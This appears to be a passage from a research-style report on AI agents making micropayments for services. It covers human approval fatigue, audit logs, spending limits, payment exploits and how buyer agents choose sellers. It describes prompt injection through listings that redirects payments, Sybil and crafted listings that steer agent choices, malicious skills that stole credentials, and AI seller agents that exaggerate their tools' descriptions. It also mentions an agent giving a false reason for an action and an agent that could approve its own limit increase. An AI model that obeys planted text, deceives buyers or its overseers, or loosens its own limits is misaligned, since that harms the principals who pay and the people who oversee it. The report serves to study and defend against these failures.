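| Every purchase | 208 | About 35 minutes | $13.00 |
| Purchases of $1 or more | 7 | 70 seconds | $11.50 |
| The plan | 1 | A few minutes | $13.00, as an estimate |
| Review afterwards | 0 | None | None |

Checking the 200 scraped pages takes 33 of the 35 minutes, but the pages account for $1 of the spending. If the reviewer earns $30 an hour, checking them costs about $17, more than the whole job costs.

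Attention is also unlikely to last. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most requests are presumably safe, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one ordinary request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If the firm's agent bought its pages first, the approval requests for the report, the clips and the GPU hour would all come after request number 200.

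The testers were working in a practice environment where nothing of their own was at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for "auto mode", which replaces these requests with a classifier that reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that it is better than constant confirmation but points out that the remaining 11% would still have gone through. The test also used shell commands, so it doesn't show how well people or classifiers can judge a purchase.

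*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had chosen to let actions through without a prompt. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A payment request such as "Pay 1.50 USDC to this address" can be just as uninformative, because it leaves out the product, the alternatives and the reason for the purchase.

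Software shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as lasting consent. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Attackers could exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out. In a pay-per-call market, a dishonest seller could do this easily by splitting one service into dozens of tiny charges and putting the bad one near the end.

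*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests keeping reviewers alert by planting known errors to see whether they catch them, and by separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from the result. The firm could slip a fake $9 clip from an unknown seller into the queue, and have someone other than the person waiting for the video approve the spending. Neither is likely to be worth the trouble for a $13 job.

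### Approval by threshold, by plan and after the fact

A price threshold for approval saves the reviewer's attention for purchases that matter more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for this by comparing two imagined systems, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second reviewer sees more actions but is more likely to approve a bad one. With a $1 threshold, the product video needs seven approvals, for the six clips and the GPU hour, which account for 88% of the spending.

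However, price is a poor guide to harm. An agent could send photographs of an unreleased product to a one-cent image service without reaching any sensible approval threshold. It could also spend the leftover $7 on 1,400 more pages at half a cent each, unless the threshold applies to total spending as well as single payments. With prepaid credit, the reviewer approves one $1 token from Apify and then sees none of the runs that the agent pays for with it. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator based oversight on the kind of action. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, needed active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. A wallet could similarly require approval for any purchase that sends out confidential files or involves a new seller, whatever the price.

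Approving a plan means making one decision about the whole job. The agent would list four items (pages, report, clips and GPU time), each with a seller, a quantity and a maximum price. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people read the plans. Some of those rejections are surely about taste or design, so the gap doesn't measure how much better people are at spotting danger in a plan.

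Having a person approve the agent's plan has two weaknesses as a control. The agent may discover halfway through that it needs something else, and must then stop or depart from what the person approved. The approval also has little effect unless the wallet software checks each payment against the plan. AP2's open mandates nearly provide this check, but only with sellers that support them.

Reviewing purchases afterwards takes the least time up front and doesn't interrupt the agent. It can also reveal patterns, such as rising prices from one seller, that nobody would notice in a single request. But it comes too late to stop the purchase. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitoring flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo earlier steps. A settled x402 payment is already in the seller's wallet, and the agent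 can't take back files it has sent to a seller. Late review is tolerable for the scraped pages, where the firm risks at most about a dollar and some poor data. For the video job, the firm would do best to approve a plan, have the wallet block anything outside it, and check a sample of the pages at the end.

### What a purchase log must hold

Anyone reviewing a purchase afterwards has only the records to work from, and payment systems keep some by default. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system for charging agents by the call in ordinary currency, and the system's log is fairly typical. Each entry has a time, an event type, the address of the service, reference numbers, an amount, a status and a reason. The reason gives the payment system's grounds for allowing or blocking the payment, for example that it would exceed the daily budget, but not why the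 agent was buying the data.

To reconstruct that, a reviewer needs:

- the principal's instruction, with the limits and any approved plan that applied at the time;
- the listings and instruction files that the agent had read, saved as they stood at that moment, including the offers it passed over;
- the step of the task that led to the purchase, and the agent's stated reason;
- whatever a human approver saw, and the decision that person made;
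- the exact request, the seller's terms, the signed payment and the receipt;
- the result, and what the agent did with it.

Suppose the reviewer finds that the agent paid $3.20 per clip when other sellers charged far less. The payment record shows an amount and an address, but the saved listings show that the agent had seen cheaper offers, and the saved instruction file shows that it followed StableStudio's default. The firm can change that default, whereas a lower spending limit would only have left the job unfinished.

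The saved listings matter most when someone has planted text in them. In Louck's example of a redirected payment, the transaction has valid signatures and leaves a normal-looking audit trail. Only the listing's wording would reveal the attack, and the seller can change it a minute later.

The agent's stated reason for a purchase is useful but may be wrong, as the false denial at OpenAI showed. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic checker because a persuasive excuse could mislead the checker. As a similar precaution, software outside the agent should write the purchase log, and the reviewer should compare the stated reason with what the agent had read and done just before it paid.

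Mandates supply part of this record. According to Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, banks and regulators handling a dispute need to establish what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can establish all three, but not why the agent chose one permitted seller over another. The firm has to log that reason itself. A single entry can cover a batch of 200 page purchases, as long as every payment refers back to it.

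## Spending limits and what they bound

The $20 in the firm's wallet caps its losses, but a company that runs several agents from one larger wallet needs finer control. A spending limit is a rule, enforced outside the model, that blocks payments above a set amount. The protection it provides depends on what counts toward the limit and which software keeps the count.

### What a limit can count

A limit per call sets the highest price the agent may pay for one request. A limit per provider caps the total that goes to one seller. A limit per period covers everything the wallet spends in a day, week or month, and a limit per task covers everything spent on one job, however long it takes. For the product video, which should cost $13, the firm might choose these settings:

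| Limit | Possible setting | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per call | $2.50 | A $12.50 video clip | Thousands of one-cent calls |
| Per provider | $9 | A second set of six clips from the same seller | More charges by that seller under another address |
| Per period | $20 a day | A loop that spends hundreds of dollars overnight | Another $20 after midnight |
| Per task | $15 | Any mix of purchases above $15 | Another $15 for the next task |

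A limit that is too low also wastes money. With $10 for the task, the agent could buy the pages, the report and five clips for $9.00. The wallet would then reject the payment for the sixth clip, and the firm would have paid for most of a video it can't finish.

A per-provider limit alone doesn't cap what one seller can collect. Suppose the firm allows $5 per provider, sets no overall limit and has $100 in the wallet. A seller with ten listings, each with its own payment address, can collect $50 without any payment breaking the rule, because the wallet software can't detect that the ten addresses have one owner. The limit does work against a seller that uses one address for all its listings, as the two payees that dominate Coinbase's catalogue do. A $20 limit on the whole task would cut the loss to $20, still four times what the firm meant to risk on one seller.

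### Where the limit sits

An owner can write a spending limit into the agent's prompt, build it into the client software that handles payments, set it at the wallet service that holds the signing key, or put it in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain.

A limit that exists only in the prompt is weak because the model has to apply it. "Spend no more than $15" requires the model to keep a correct total over 208 payments, include pending charges, and keep following the instruction after reading pages written by strangers. The AWS guide *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* notes that, even without an attacker, the model may pay twice after an unexpected retry or treat a seller's response as permission to spend. In Louck's trials, several models sent payments to an address planted in a listing. An attacker could plant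 a line announcing a bigger budget in the same way.

The prompt is still a good place to mention the budget. An agent told that it has $15 can choose cheaper clips from the start. Otherwise, it may have already spent the money badly by the time a purchase is refused.

Client software can keep an exact count of spending, and planted text doesn't affect its arithmetic. But many agents can run any command on their machine. If the wallet's key is also on that machine, the agent can edit the count or sign a payment without going through the software.

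A wallet service keeps the signing key on its own servers and checks each request before signing, so the agent never holds the key. The owner has to trust the service, and the spending limit covers only payments that go through it.

Smart contracts usually limit spending through an allowance. The wallet's owner records on the blockchain that a named spender may take up to, say, $50, and the token's contract rejects any transfer beyond that. This limit holds even if the wallet company's software fails. However, the contract receives only addresses and amounts, which don't show which task a payment belongs to.

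A wallet service's limits can also conflict with those in the contract. Circle warns that its wallet limits apply only to requests sent through Circle and don't cancel allowances the wallet has already granted. If the firm's agent gives a seller a $50 allowance in March and the firm lowers its monthly limit to $20 in April, the seller can still collect the $50.

### What current wallets enforce

AWS's payment service for agents, AgentCore payments, limits spending by task. It entered preview in May 2026 and is now generally available. Every payment belongs to a session, which has an expiry time and can have a spending limit. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, the service checks each request against the session's budget before signing and rejects any that would exceed it.

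A payment session's budget is optional, according to AWS's *Create a payment session*, whose example allows $100 over 60 minutes. AWS's *SessionLimits* lists only one setting, the maximum for the session, so a developer who wants to cap spending per call or per seller must do so elsewhere. The maximum also limits spending on a task only if the task stays within one session. If the task runs longer than 60 minutes and the developer's program opens a second session on the same terms, the agent can spend another $100.

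Coinbase's agent wallet has a maximum per call and a maximum per session. The owner sets both in the wallet's interface, and Coinbase states that agents can't change them, add funds or send money to arbitrary addresses. Agents can pay only x402 services, but this is a loose restriction because anyone can run a server that answers with a 402 reply and names their own address. The command-line version of the wallet keeps the per-session limits but drops this restriction, and agents can also use it to send money and trade tokens. Developers who need a limit per provider can write one with a separate Coinbase product, which can cap the value sent to each recipient and the daily total, according to Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies*.

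Circle offers spending caps over the most time periods. An owner can set limits per transaction, day, week and month at the same time, and a wallet without custom limits may spend 100 USDC a month. The owner can apply the caps to all supported blockchains or to one. If a firm sets a $20 limit for one blockchain and no global limit, the 100 USDC default still applies on the others. Circle can also restrict the wallet to approved addresses.

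These limits are of little use if the agent can raise them. Circle confirms each change with a code sent to the email address of the agent's session, so an agent that has a command line and can read that inbox could approve its own increase. AWS bars the role that configures sessions from making payments, so no single role can both raise a budget and spend it. Cobo, another wallet company, locks the limits in each agreement with an agent once the agreement takes effect.

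### What APEX measured

One of the few measurements of what spending limits do comes from APEX, an experimental payment system that Uddin and colleagues published in April 2026. It refuses any request above $10 and any that would take the day's total above $100. Scripts sent the requests, and the payments imitated UPI, India's instant bank transfer system, without moving real money. The researchers ran each of six scenarios twice under three conditions: free access, payment without limits, and payment with limits. The scenarios included normal use, overspending and two kinds of attack with fake or reused payment tokens.

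The limits reduced total spending from $550 to $400 across the six scenarios. The breakdown is less impressive:

| Scenario | Requests per run | Spending without limits | Spending with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | $200 | $100 |
| Overspending | 15 | $150 | $100 |
| The other four | 30 | $200 | $200 |

Two-thirds of the $150 saving came from refusing half of the normal requests. The "normal" script requested more money than the "overspending" one, and the limit treated them alike because it checks only amounts and totals. The paper's abstract reports a 52.8% success rate for legitimate requests, but this is the average of all six scenarios, including the two attacks, for which the rate was zero. The experiment shows that a daily limit stops spending at the set amount, but not that it can separate useful purchases from wasteful ones.

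The checks took little time to run. Normal requests averaged 87 milliseconds with limits and 107 without them, because refused requests finish early. Without payment, they took 9 milliseconds.

Uddin and colleagues also state a formal guarantee. If a day's accepted requests cost c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and the budget is B, then

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + … ≤ B.

The system keeps spending within the daily limit by refusing any request that would exceed it. The limit applies to each day separately, so with a $100 limit, an agent that malfunctions for a week can spend $700, and one that starts just before midnight can spend $200 in a few minutes. The guarantee also requires every check to use an up-to-date total. APEX ran on one machine with a single local database, and the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't reflect a larger system in which many servers draw on the same budget.

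### Several workers and one budget

Suppose a firm sets a $20 budget but pays from a company wallet that holds $200, and it divides the work among four copies of the agent. If all four copies check the budget before the software records any payment, each finds $20 unspent and buys $20 worth of services, so the firm spends $80.

The firm bears that loss, although it receives $80 worth of services. If the wallet had held only $20, the blockchain would have rejected any payment the balance couldn't cover, and any seller that had delivered before collecting its money would have borne the loss instead.

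Louck measured a close relative of this failure in a reproduction of part of AP2's sample code. The code looks up whether a payment token has been used, makes the payment, and only then marks the token as used. Two requests tried to redeem the same token at once, in 200 trials for each setup:

| Setup | Trials in which the token was spent twice |
|---|---|
| One worker process | 0% |
| Two processes, 0.1 milliseconds between check and record | 30% |
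| Two processes, 2 milliseconds between check and record | 57% |
| Two processes, started in step | 100% |

These figures are for one token spent twice, not for a shared budget, so they don't give the odds of the $80 case, but they show that a very short delay is enough to allow double spending. Settlement takes much longer than 2 milliseconds. Ling and colleagues measured a median of 1.1 seconds on Arbitrum, one of the blockchains that carry x402 payments. Software that waits for settlement before updating the budget would leave a gap hundreds of times longer than the longest in Louck's table.

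Louck also found a race condition in the shared budget of CoralOS, an open-source server that coordinates agents, though only by reading its code. Version 1.4.0 fixed this by making each payment wait until the previous payment's budget check and deduction had finished.

AgentCore deals with the problem by reserving money before it pays. According to AWS's *Technical deep dive* (2026), the service subtracts the price from the available budget in a single indivisible step, processes the payment, and then confirms the subtraction or, if the payment failed, restores the money. In the firm's case, the first copy's $20 reservation would leave nothing, so the service would refuse the other three. AWS hasn't published test results for this design, but Louck tested a gate that also checks the budget and deducts the price in one step. Given three simultaneous requests for 60 units each from a budget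 of 100, the gate allowed one payment and refused the other two.

Reservations can block purchases that the budget could have covered. If four copies each reserve $5 for "upto" jobs that turn out to cost $1, a fifth copy is refused even though the firm has spent only $4. Releasing the reserved money after a reported failure is also risky. Ling and colleagues point out that a facilitator that stops waiting may report a failure for a payment that the blockchain later confirms. The safest rule is to keep the money reserved until the signed authorization has settled or expired.

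### The ceiling in an "upto" payment

An "upto" authorization sets a spending limit, but in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling and colleagues found that its charges lack the single-use number that protects an "exact" payment. So a seller can charge the same authorization repeatedly until the allowance runs out.

An authorization that covers many calls is worth stealing because a thief can spend what remains on it. The researchers replayed a $1 authorization for a service that charged $0.01 a call. It paid for up to 99 further calls, and the attack worked in all ten trials. A thief would need to capture the message on its way to the seller, for example at a proxy server that decrypts the traffic. The principal then pays up to 99 cents for the thief's calls, and the seller gets its money as usual. The thief can't exceed the $1 ceiling, but an agent that signs for $50 so that it can sign less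 often puts fifty times as much at risk.

The overdraft attack makes the seller lose money. Before starting work, the seller's software checks only that the buyer's allowance is above a small minimum, and it doesn't reserve any of that money. Ling and colleagues tested the attack on an AI text service from Thirdweb, a blockchain software company, by sending 50 requests at once against an allowance of one cent. All 50 passed the check and ran, producing text worth about 4.7 cents, but only four payments settled. The seller collected roughly a tenth of a cent, or 2% of what it was owed.

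The researchers attribute the 46 failures to the overdraft. That can't fully explain them, because one cent should have covered about ten answers of average length. Either way, the buyer's limit worked, and the seller took the loss.

A single request can also leave the seller unpaid if its cost exceeds what remains of the allowance. The settlement fails, the allowance stays as it was, and the buyer can use the authorization again until it expires, by default after 24 hours. An honest agent would cause this too if it asked for a long answer when its allowance was nearly empty.

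Even when the seller gets paid, the price may not cover its costs. Many language models write hidden "thinking" text before they answer, and the seller pays to generate it. If the seller charges only for the visible answer, a buyer can exploit it by sending prompts that need a lot of thinking. Suppose an answer costs the seller 1 cent with no thinking and 9 cents with the most thinking a prompt can provoke. If the seller charges 1 cent, it recovers a ninth of its cost in the worst case, but if it charges 9 cents, honest buyers with easy questions pay nine times the cost. The best compromise is 3 cents, the square root of 1 × 9. At that price, those honest buyers pay three times the cost, and the seller recovers a third of its cost in the worst case.

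Ling and colleagues prove more generally that if the hidden text can be Θ times as long as the visible answer, no price based on the visible answer alone can keep both ratios below √(1 + Θ). In the example, Θ is 8. A seller can avoid this limit by charging for the hidden text as well, but the buyer then has to trust the seller's count of that text, which it can't check.

The researchers propose two ways to protect sellers from doing unpaid work. The facilitator could move the full ceiling into escrow before the job starts and refund the unused part, but this adds delay and blockchain fees. Alternatively, the seller could collect payment every 1,000 tokens and stop when a payment fails. In the researchers' tests, this second method capped the loss from an interrupted answer at a tenth of a cent. Together with their other defenses, it added about 28 milliseconds to a typical one-second request.

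Few sellers are exposed so far. The researchers found 39 "upto" services in Coinbase's catalogue and confirmed that 16 were live. AgentCore has since added support for the scheme, so its use may grow.

### Runaway spending

AWS puts runaway spending first among the risks of agent payments. Its guide describes an agent that runs unattended for long periods and keeps buying because of a bad prompt or an attack. The guide doesn't cite an incident, and the overspending in APEX came from a script. Both sources explain how runaway spending could happen, but not how often it does.

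Payment records are little help. TRM's count of agent wallets, for example, would not have included an agent that was stuck in a loop and paid the same price every time.

The price per call gives some idea of how quickly an agent stuck in a loop could do damage. An agent that makes a one-cent call every second would empty the firm's $20 wallet in about 33 minutes and use up Circle's default monthly limit in just under three hours. In AWS's example session, the 60-minute expiry would stop the agent after it had spent $36, well before it reached the $100 budget. Expensive calls leave much less time to react, since an agent that repeatedly bought $1.60 video clips would spend $19.20 in 12 calls. AWS suggests alarms on the rate of spending, which could catch the one-cent loop early but might not give anyone time to stop the video loop.

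### Does a small budget make an agent safe?

It's tempting to treat a small budget as a general safety measure, on the grounds that an agent with $20 can't do much. For purchases whose harm grows with their cost, this is partly right. The same $20 goes much further on some services than on others:

| Service | Price | What $20 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from X (Apify) | 2,500 for $1 | 50,000 posts |
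| Web searches (You.com) | $0.005 each | 4,000 searches |
| Still images (skills.sh) | About $0.01 each | About 2,000 images |
| Clips from the cheapest video model (skills.sh) | $0.04 each | 500 clips |
| H100 processor time (fal) | $2.49 an hour | 8 hours |

Eight hours on one processor is far too little to train a large language model, so a $20 limit rules that out. The limit is a much weaker barrier to collecting personal information, since 50,000 posts could cover a great many people.

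Some harm doesn't depend on the amount spent. The agent might send the firm's customer list to a data-cleaning service that charges one cent, or the seller's reply might contain planted instructions that lead the agent to delete files with tools it already had. A lower budget wouldn't prevent either outcome unless it was too low to buy anything. Uddin and colleagues accordingly claim only that their limit bounds "monetary damage".

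AWS recommends routing paid tools through a gateway that can refuse a call, whatever its price, because of the agent's identity, the tool or the contents of the request. The firm could use such a rule to block its agent from uploading files to outside services. Such a rule would be less reliable at catching customer names typed into an ordinary search, because the gateway would have to recognize them in free text.

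## Choosing a provider: descriptions, reputation and vetting

Limits and gateways restrict what an agent can spend and send, but the agent still has to pick a seller. In the product video example, it needs 200 pages about competing products and has never used any of the scrapers on offer. It can judge them by their own descriptions, other buyers' ratings, or any checks someone has run on the service. Descriptions and ratings are plentiful and easy to fake. Checks are harder to fake, but most catalogues run only a few, and those rarely cover the quality of the service.

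### When AI agents write the descriptions

A listing's description is usually a few hundred characters of text from the seller, who can now have an AI agent write it. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects buyers. The researchers used real scraping tools from Apify's store to set up two markets, one for Amazon data and one for Instagram data, with ten competing tools in each. The Amazon market had two scrapers of product pages, three of search results, two of bestseller lists and two of reviews, plus a database of sellers' contact details. The listings described all ten as Amazon data tools.

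Buyers in the Amazon market needed answers to 360 questions, each about one of twelve facts (such as price or bestseller rank) for one of thirty products. The Instagram market had 360 questions about thirty accounts. Before either market opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account to learn which questions it could answer. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of its market's questions, the second best could answer 83%, and four could answer none. A buyer choosing tools at random would have succeeded 28% of the time.

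The buyers were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For each question, the buyer saw ten tool descriptions in random order, without prices, usage counts or sellers' names, and picked one tool. Each tool also had a seller agent, which knew what inputs the tool accepted and had one real example of its output. After each round, the seller saw all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool, and could then rewrite its tool's description within Apify's 300-character limit. It was told to get chosen more often in the next round, and was told nothing about honesty or exaggeration.

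The sellers had 19 chances to rewrite. The researchers repeated the experiment with five models as sellers, which gave 20 markets in all. In every one, the descriptions came to claim more kinds of data than the vendors' originals, including data that the tools mostly failed to return. The researchers call this "toolflation", by analogy with money that loses value as more of it circulates. How much it hurt buyers depended on the model:

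| Model writing the Amazon descriptions | Claude Code's success | Codex's success | Best tool's share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vendors' originals) | 87–88% | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94% | 89% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90% | 87% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 29% | 11% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, buyers did about as well as if they had chosen at random. About half of the data types it listed in its descriptions did not appear in the output example it had been shown. The sellers also copied their most popular rivals, and in one round six tools' descriptions opened with the same sentence as that of the product scraper they had copied. Once the descriptions looked alike, buyers chose the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of questions. On Instagram questions, their success rate fell from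 74–80% to 40%.

The contact database shows why a seller would misdescribe its tool. The database couldn't answer any of the 360 questions, and no buyer chose it while its description was accurate. When its Gemini seller described it as a product scraper, Claude Code chose it up to 53 times in a round. The seller twice went back to describing it as a contact database, and each time it got no customers until the seller copied the product scrapers again.

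Under the other four models, buyers' success rose in eleven of the sixteen markets and never ended more than seven points below its starting level. Some self-promotion was useful, because a list of named fields helped buyers tell the capable tools apart. The best seller could still lose out, as when DeepSeek's sellers cut the top Amazon tool's share of buyers' choices from 63% to 21%. Buyers barely suffered, because those choices went to other capable tools.

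The exaggeration was easy to correct. In a shorter rerun, the researchers told the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools returned, and Claude Code's success rate over the later rounds was 94%, compared with 41% under the original instruction. When they told the sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being chosen, the rate was 30%. But vendors write their seller agents' instructions, and they may lose sales if the descriptions are honest.

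Buyers in the experiment were less able to protect themselves than most real buyers. They started each question with no memory of earlier purchases, whereas an agent buying 200 pages would notice if the first few came back empty. All the sellers in a market also used the same model. The 30% figure therefore shows how bad things can get when buyers have only descriptions to go on and every seller inflates them. It isn't an estimate for Apify's actual store, where the vendors' own descriptions served buyers well.

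### The economics of claims that nobody can check

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send and the receiver can't verify it. Such messages can be informative when both sides want the same outcome. A seller's note that its scraper accepts only German web addresses is probably true, because unsuitable requests waste everyone's time. But every seller wants the sale, so good and bad sellers have the same reason to claim that their tool returns every product field, and the buyer learns nothing from the claim. Tang and colleagues point out that this theory predicts inflated descriptions in general. It doesn't explain why four of the five models held back even though inflated claims could be profitable, and that restraint was the buyers' only protection in those markets.

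If buyers can't tell good services from bad, the good ones may also leave the market. George Akerlof described this in 1970, using bad used cars, or "lemons", as his example. Suppose an answer is worth 1 cent to a buyer. A good scraper answers 90% of requests and costs its owner 0.7 cents per request, while a poor one answers 10% and costs almost nothing. A buyer who could tell them apart would pay up to 0.9 cents per request for the good one, and both sides would gain. If the buyer can't tell them apart and knows that half are poor, they expect an answer half the time and will pay at most 0.5 cents. The good scraper can't cover its costs at that price. Once it closes, a request is worth only 0.1 cents to the buyer. In the toolflation experiment, prices were fixed and no tool could leave, so the harm showed up as unanswered questions.

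One way to make sellers' claims more trustworthy is to make them verifiable. The best seller then has a reason to publish its results, and so does the second best, which doesn't want buyers to mistake it for a worse one, and so on down the ranking. Eventually buyers can assume that a seller that publishes no results is a poor one. The other way is to make false claims expensive, for example by requiring the seller to put up a deposit that it loses if its claim is false.

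### Crafted and duplicated listings

The sellers in the toolflation experiment had ordinary commercial instructions, but in *Five Attacks on x402*, Li and colleagues tested a seller who deliberately tries to make agents choose its service. They built an imitation of the search tool that x402 agents use and filled it with entries from a public catalogue. The tool matched the words in each query against services' names, descriptions and tags, and returned a shortlist of up to ten services, from which a language model chose one. The test covered 12 categories, with 15 queries in each, and used three models (MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.3 and Sonnet 4.5).

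The researchers first added one listing per category with a name and description written to win. The models chose these listings between 68.8% and 71.8% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers added ordinary-looking listings under different domain names, as a seller with several Sybil identities could. A single listing won 27.5% of choices, and five together won 60.2%.

Random choice from a full shortlist of ten would give one listing 10% of the choices and five listings 50%. The five Sybils did only a little better than chance, while the crafted listing did about seven times better than chance. Persuasive wording therefore looks like the stronger technique, although an attacker could use both.

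Competition reduced the Sybils' share of choices. Five Sybils won 93% of choices for document generation, which had few rivals, but only about 16% for cryptocurrency data, which had many. For image generation they won about 81%. These figures are rough because each rests on 15 queries per model. The study measured only which listing the models picked, not whether the service behind it cheated anyone.

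The attack costs little beyond hosting and domain names. Unlike the Gemini sellers' exaggeration, it can't be fixed with an instruction to be honest, because the attacker writes the instructions. A crafted listing stands out among plain ones and should lose some of its advantage as rivals improve theirs, whereas toolflation did the most harm when all ten sellers took part. Reading listings carefully does little to protect a buyer agent from either, and software that scans listings for hidden instructions will miss a plain false claim, such as that a tool returns forty fields.

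### Ratings on a public registry

An agent that can't rely on descriptions might look for other buyers' opinions. ERC-8004, a standard also known as "Trustless Agents", lets buyers record them on a blockchain. It launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that lists its services. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but it wasn't yet running on the main networks in mid-May. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to May 13 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

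| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registrations could lead a buyer to a service. Most of the others were placeholders or had incomplete files, and on Ethereum 53% had no link to a file. Reserving an identity before a service is ready is legitimate, but the registry doesn't distinguish reserved identities from working services. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many agents are for hire.

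A rating consists of a number and two labels, which the reviewer can choose freely. Some reviewers score out of 5, others score out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, even ratings with the same label, "review", use different scales, so a score of 4 may be very good or terrible.

The registry's summary function takes a plain average, which one rating can move as far as the reviewer likes. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants the average to be *t*, the attacker can submit a single rating of

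(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

For an agent with nine ratings that average 40, one rating of 540 raises the average to 90. One rating of about −155,000 would likewise cut the average of the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero. If the registry capped ratings at 100, the attacker in the first example would need 45 top ratings, which would cost about 12 cents on Base. Even with that cap, the median agent needs just one more top rating to reach an average of 90.

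Submitting a rating costs little compared with the income a good score might protect. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in x402 payments, 259 times the cost of a rating.

Reviewers also don't need to have bought anything. The registry bars only an agent's owner and authorized operators from rating it, and an owner can get around this by using a new wallet. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent a USDC transfer of the type that x402 commonly uses.

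Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as Sybils when their wallets traced back to the same original source of funds. This doesn't prove common ownership, since a company that sets up wallets for its customers would look the same. However, the largest groups also rated long lists of agents using the same scores and labels, as a script would. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had typically raised the score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A buyer therefore can't rely on a bad score either.

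ERC-8004's designers expected each buyer to choose which reviewers to count, because Sybils can distort the raw average score. But the systems they expected to help buyers judge reviewers don't exist yet. For now, an agent can use the registry to find a service, but learns almost nothing from it about whether to pay for that service.

### Open catalogues and curated stores

ClawHub, the main marketplace for extensions to the OpenClaw agent, shows what can happen when nobody checks sellers before they publish. It offers "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent loads. In early 2026, anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish one. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compiles security firms' reports of what followed. Koi Security disclosed a coordinated campaign on February 1, and within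 four days another team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings to rise in the rankings. Users who installed the attackers' skills lost passwords, API keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. A pay-per-call service usually has less access to a user's data because it runs on the seller's computers. But an attacker who can publish for free under any number of names has the same advantage in a catalogue of services.

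Coinbase's catalogue, formerly the Bazaar and now the Agentic Market catalog, has also been very open. According to x402's *Bazaar (Discovery Layer)*, a seller using Coinbase's facilitator once had only to switch on a "discoverable" setting to be listed. Coinbase now adds a service after its first successful payment, if its address returns a valid 402 response and a correctly formatted description. It also screens descriptions for text that could instruct an agent, before and after listing. An older version of the guide, Coinbase's *Get discovered (Bazaar)*, had no such rule. Services drop out of the catalogue after 30 days without a payment.

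These rules remove dead services and some hostile text, but a determined seller can satisfy them cheaply. The seller can make the first payment from a second wallet, then another every 30 days. Coinbase ranks services partly by their number of buyers and volume of payments. Unless it discounts payments between linked wallets, a seller can fake both as cheaply as the operator lnpay did. Coinbase also limits the number of search results from one domain. That would stop a single site from flooding the results, but the five Sybils in the server-selection test each had their own domain.

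To qualify for Coinbase's curated tier, a service must have been available at least 99% of the time over 30 days, pass regular health checks, and document its inputs, prices and errors. Coinbase's staff then choose among those that qualify. Circle's marketplace, which has more than 600 services, is also selective. Both companies' routine checks show that a service is running, and Circle's also show that the seller's wallet isn't on a sanctions list. A scraper could pass all of these checks and still return last year's prices.

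Apify limits descriptions to 300 characters and publishes usage figures, which give buyers a rough idea of a tool's popularity. Popularity doesn't show that a tool suits a particular job. *Toolflation* filled its Amazon market with the ten most popular eligible tools from a search for "amazon", and four of them couldn't answer any questions.

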